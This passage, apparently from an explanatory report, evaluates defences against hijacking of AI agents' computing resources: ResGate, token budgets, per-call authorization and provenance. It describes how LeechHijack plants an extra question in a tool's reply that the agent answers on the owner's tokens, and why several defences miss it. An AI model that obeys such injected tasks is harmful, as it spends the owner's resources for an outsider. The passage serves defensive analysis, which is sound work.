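| ResGate | 23.6% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 89.3% | 97.3% | 94.7% |

AgentDoG made almost no difference to the attacks. The prompt policy and AlignmentCheck each stopped about a third of them, but each also lowered the share of authorized tasks the agent completed by about 25 percentage points. These two defences seem to have made the agent less likely to use resources for anyone. For material resources, AlignmentCheck lowered the attack success rate by 12 points and the completion rate for authorized tasks by 11.

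ResGate did much better on both measures. It was weakest at protecting private information, where 58.7% of attacks still succeeded, and stronger in the two computing categories.

Completion of authorized tasks fell by only 1.1 points on average, but the changes were larger for some types of resource. Completion fell from 95.3% to 78.0% for tasks involving communication channels and rose from 85.3% to 97.3% for material resources. ResGate can only block requests or let them through, so blocking can't explain the rise. The line naming the authenticated owner may have made the agent more likely to carry out requests, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

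### What did the test measure?

Zeng and colleagues took the 750 attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent and counted how many ResGate would let through, without running the attacks again. Based on the published rates, ResGate would block about 540 and let through about 210. This method assumes that those 210 would succeed again and that the attacks that failed the first time would fail again. Neither assumption is quite right, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. The first overcounts successful attacks, while the second undercounts them.

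The permissions in the test were extremely simple. For the attacks, the list named no authorized users and let anonymous requesters only read a status, such as the remaining quota. The model in step 2 must therefore have missed all 210 attacks, because it either failed to identify a valuable resource in the request or misclassified the request as a status check. A better model might stop more of them without changing the list.

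For the authorized tasks, the list named one owner and allowed him every action in every category. A much simpler rule, to allow all requests from the authenticated owner and refuse all others, would have blocked every attack in this test without refusing any authorized task.

ResGate improves on that rule by letting strangers make harmless requests. The test included no such requests, so it doesn't show how many ResGate would wrongly refuse. It also included nobody with partial permissions, such as a colleague who may use the model quota but not the graphics card. Mistakes about the category, such as the confusion over graphics cards noted earlier, would matter more for such users.

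The comparison with the other defences is also uneven. The paper describes the authenticated identity only as part of ResGate, so the other defences apparently had no information about who sent a message. This information probably accounts for some of ResGate's lead. The result is still useful because a company chat system can usually identify which account sent a message and could pass this on to the agent.

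### An extra task that arrives later

LeechHijack would bypass ResGate because its extra question arrives in a tool's reply, which ResGate never reads. The same applies to an instruction on a web page that the agent opens during the task.

An owner could run the check again on every tool reply, treating the tool's developer as a requester without permissions. This would add a model call for each reply, and Zeng and colleagues did not test it. The check would also have to count answering a short question as a use of resources, but its current instructions focus on things like service credits, graphics cards and cloud computing. If tokens counted as a valuable resource, the check would flag all of the agent's work, because every reply uses tokens.

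To succeed, an extra task has to enter the agent's context, use some of the owner's tokens and send out its answer. A defence could intervene at any of these points.

### Keeping tool data separate from instructions

An agent that treated everything in a tool's reply as data would have no reason to answer a question it found there. Zhang and colleagues, who built LeechHijack, mention structured queries, an existing defence against prompt injection that strictly separates the developer's prompt from the user's data. They tested LeechHijack mainly against code scanners and transcript judges, so their results don't show how well this separation would prevent the diversion of an agent's computing resources.

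Applying the same separation to tool replies would make agents less useful, because they use these replies to decide what to do next. A search tool's reply may direct the agent to more results on page two, and an error message may identify which field to correct. An agent that ignored all such directions would fail at ordinary tasks, so it would need some way to tell the helpful ones from others, such as a direction to answer a geography question.

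For simple tools, the owner could instead restrict the form of the reply. A date formatter that may return only a list of dates cannot return a question. MCP already recommends checking structured replies against a format the tool declares, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Persistent Billable State*, a study of tools that run up an agent's bill.

But the tool's developer writes that declaration, and a malicious developer could include a field for free text, so the owner would have to impose a stricter format. Even this wouldn't help with search and browser tools, which have to return free text to be useful.

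### How tight can a token budget be?

A token budget limits how many tokens an agent may use, whoever the work is for. Normal runs vary so much in token use that a budget tight enough to stop an extra task would also stop many of them.

Suppose normal token use has a standard deviation of s, an extra task uses e tokens, and the owner sets the budget at the normal average plus e. If use follows a normal distribution, the share of clean runs that exceed the budget is

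1 − Φ(e / s)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below the point x standard deviations above the mean. The following results use the 40% spread from earlier.

| What the budget covers | Extra task as share of normal use | Clean runs or calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A whole run, DeepSeek on GAIA | 7.8% | 42% |
| A whole run, LeechHijack's average | 18.6% | 32% |
| One model call after a tool's reply | 78% | 2.6% |

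Even these budgets would let about half of the hijacked runs or calls through, because adding e to an average run brings it exactly to the limit. The figures are rough, since runs that use very many tokens are more common in practice than in a normal distribution.

The last row uses the earlier example of a run with ten equal calls. A separate budget for the work after each tool's reply seems much more practical than one for the whole run, but about 23% of clean runs would still exceed the limit on at least one call. The owner might do better to treat an exceeded limit as a warning and investigate a tool that repeatedly causes it.

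### Budgets that researchers have tested

None of the three systems described here sets a budget for each tool, and their tests did not include work diverted to an outsider. The tests do show how much budgets reduce usefulness.

*Bounded Autonomy* gives each subtask a single token budget, based on the upper range of what clean runs needed. The agent cannot get a new budget by retrying or changing its plan. If the budget runs out, the agent may draw on a small reserve shared across the whole task. A subtask counts as finished only when trusted software has checked the result in the company's records, for example by looking up an order.

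Without an attack, the budgets hardly affected performance. Agents using Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of customer-service and similar tasks with or without them, and total token use rose by 0.2% with them. Agents using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 83% of tasks without the budgets and 86% with them.

How well the budgets contained an attack depended on its type. The budgets reduced average use from 912,800 tokens to about 211,000 when a tool returned its largest block of useless text, but saved only 5.1% when the tool kept returning errors. In the worst case, where several tool replies left large amounts of text in the context, the budgets saved 22.5% of the tokens but reduced task completion from 57% to 43%. Without the reserve, agents under attack completed only 21% to 31% of tasks, compared with 55% to 64% with it.

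An extra task of 9,000 tokens would add 5% to the average clean Qwen run, so it would probably fit within these budgets. The system also requires the company to define the subtasks in advance and check their results automatically, which is easier for a task like changing a flight than for open-ended research.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues limited the size of the prompt, its growth between calls, the number of tool calls and the total spending. They applied these limits to records of 41 attacks that kept adding to the owner's bill. Even the loosest of three settings would have stopped all 41.

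Some of the limits also interrupted legitimate work. At the middle setting, the cap on consecutive tool calls stopped all 60 long test workflows at the sixth turn. In a separate test of the spending limit, agents completed 13 of 24 workflows under a fixed cap of 10 cents, and 22 of 24 when the software released up to 6 cents more after verifying progress.

Releasing money as an agent makes progress would not necessarily stop it from working for someone else, because in a covert hijacking the owner's task also makes progress. The agent would reach its normal milestones, receive the extra money and still be able to spend some of it on the outsider's question.

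The researchers also scanned 3,830 public MCP code repositories and found signs of at least one of their four kinds of limit in only 71. This is weak evidence of how many owners are protected, because the scan covered tool servers and connection software, while the researchers recommend putting the limits in the owner's harness.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 cases across 21 frameworks in which agents spent more than expected. Khan also built a budget system that reserves money before each model call and refuses calls that would exceed the cap. It never went over the cap in 160 live runs at different model settings. A four-line counter worked just as well for a single agent, so basic protection against runaway spending can be simple.

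Sharing a budget among several agents is harder. When agents could spend from a shared counter at the same time without a lock, they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. A properly locked counter prevented this.

By default, Khan's system reserves four to six times a call's actual cost, which can tie up money the owner needs for other work. It also can't guarantee its spending cap for models that charge for hidden reasoning, because the limit on visible output doesn't cover reasoning tokens. Hijackers would be especially interested in these models, since they want free reasoning.

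### Authorizing each tool call

A check on tool calls could stop the answer from reaching the attacker. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent may use and deciding whether it may make a particular call. An agent with access to a refund tool, for example, should not be able to send arbitrary amounts to arbitrary accounts.

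A review of the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments found that all of them let a developer choose which tools are available, but none checked by default whether the specific values in a call were authorized. Developers can add this check themselves.

His own system, ScopeGate, puts a check between the model and the tools. The tool must be on the operator's list, and restricted arguments, such as an account number, must have approved values. Payments must be below a set limit, and some calls need a trusted key that prevents accidental repeats. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error during the check. No language model takes part in the decision, and the operator must not take any rules from a model's output.

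ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set. A model that learned why each attempt had failed then made 29 more unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked those too. It allowed all 10 harmless calls in a separate test, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as about 26%. The main burden on an owner is listing approved values, since a legitimate task that needs an unlisted one will stop.

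All the payments were simulated, and none of the tests involved diverted computing. The approach could suit large jobs on a graphics card. An owner might approve particular programs, data sets and running times, and the check would block any job that trained a stranger's model on a stranger's data. It would be much less useful for a general shell tool, where one line of text can start almost any program.

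To work against LeechHijack, the check would have to examine what the agent sends back to the tool. If the date formatter accepts only dates, the answer to a geography question can't get through. The owner still pays for the answer, because the agent has already worked it out, but the attacker gets nothing and so has no reason to attack. But a search tool has to accept free text, so an answer could pass as a search query.

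*AgentCap* (2026) also proposes authorizing agents' actions while they run. It uses capabilities, which in computer security are credentials that each grant a specific right.

### Provenance and attestation

Zhang and colleagues conclude from LeechHijack that agents need "computational provenance and resource attestation". Provenance would record what caused each piece of work, and attestation would provide trustworthy evidence of the resources it used. Their abstract doesn't describe a design for either.

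The ledger in *Bounded Autonomy* already provides part of such a record, because it links each model call's tokens to a subtask. But if the agent handles an outsider's question while formatting some dates, the ledger will assign the tokens for both to the date-formatting subtask. Recording token use by tool call, as suggested earlier, would be more precise.

Checking who may use which resource still wouldn't establish whom the work was for. The model reads the owner's request and the tool's reply together and may deal with both in one response. The harness can record everything the model read, but not which part led to which tokens.

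Attestation has a similar limit. A reliable receipt could show that a call used 9,000 tokens, which would guard against false usage figures, but not whose question the agent had answered. Both ideas are more promising for graphics-card jobs, where a record can link a program and data set to the person who requested them.
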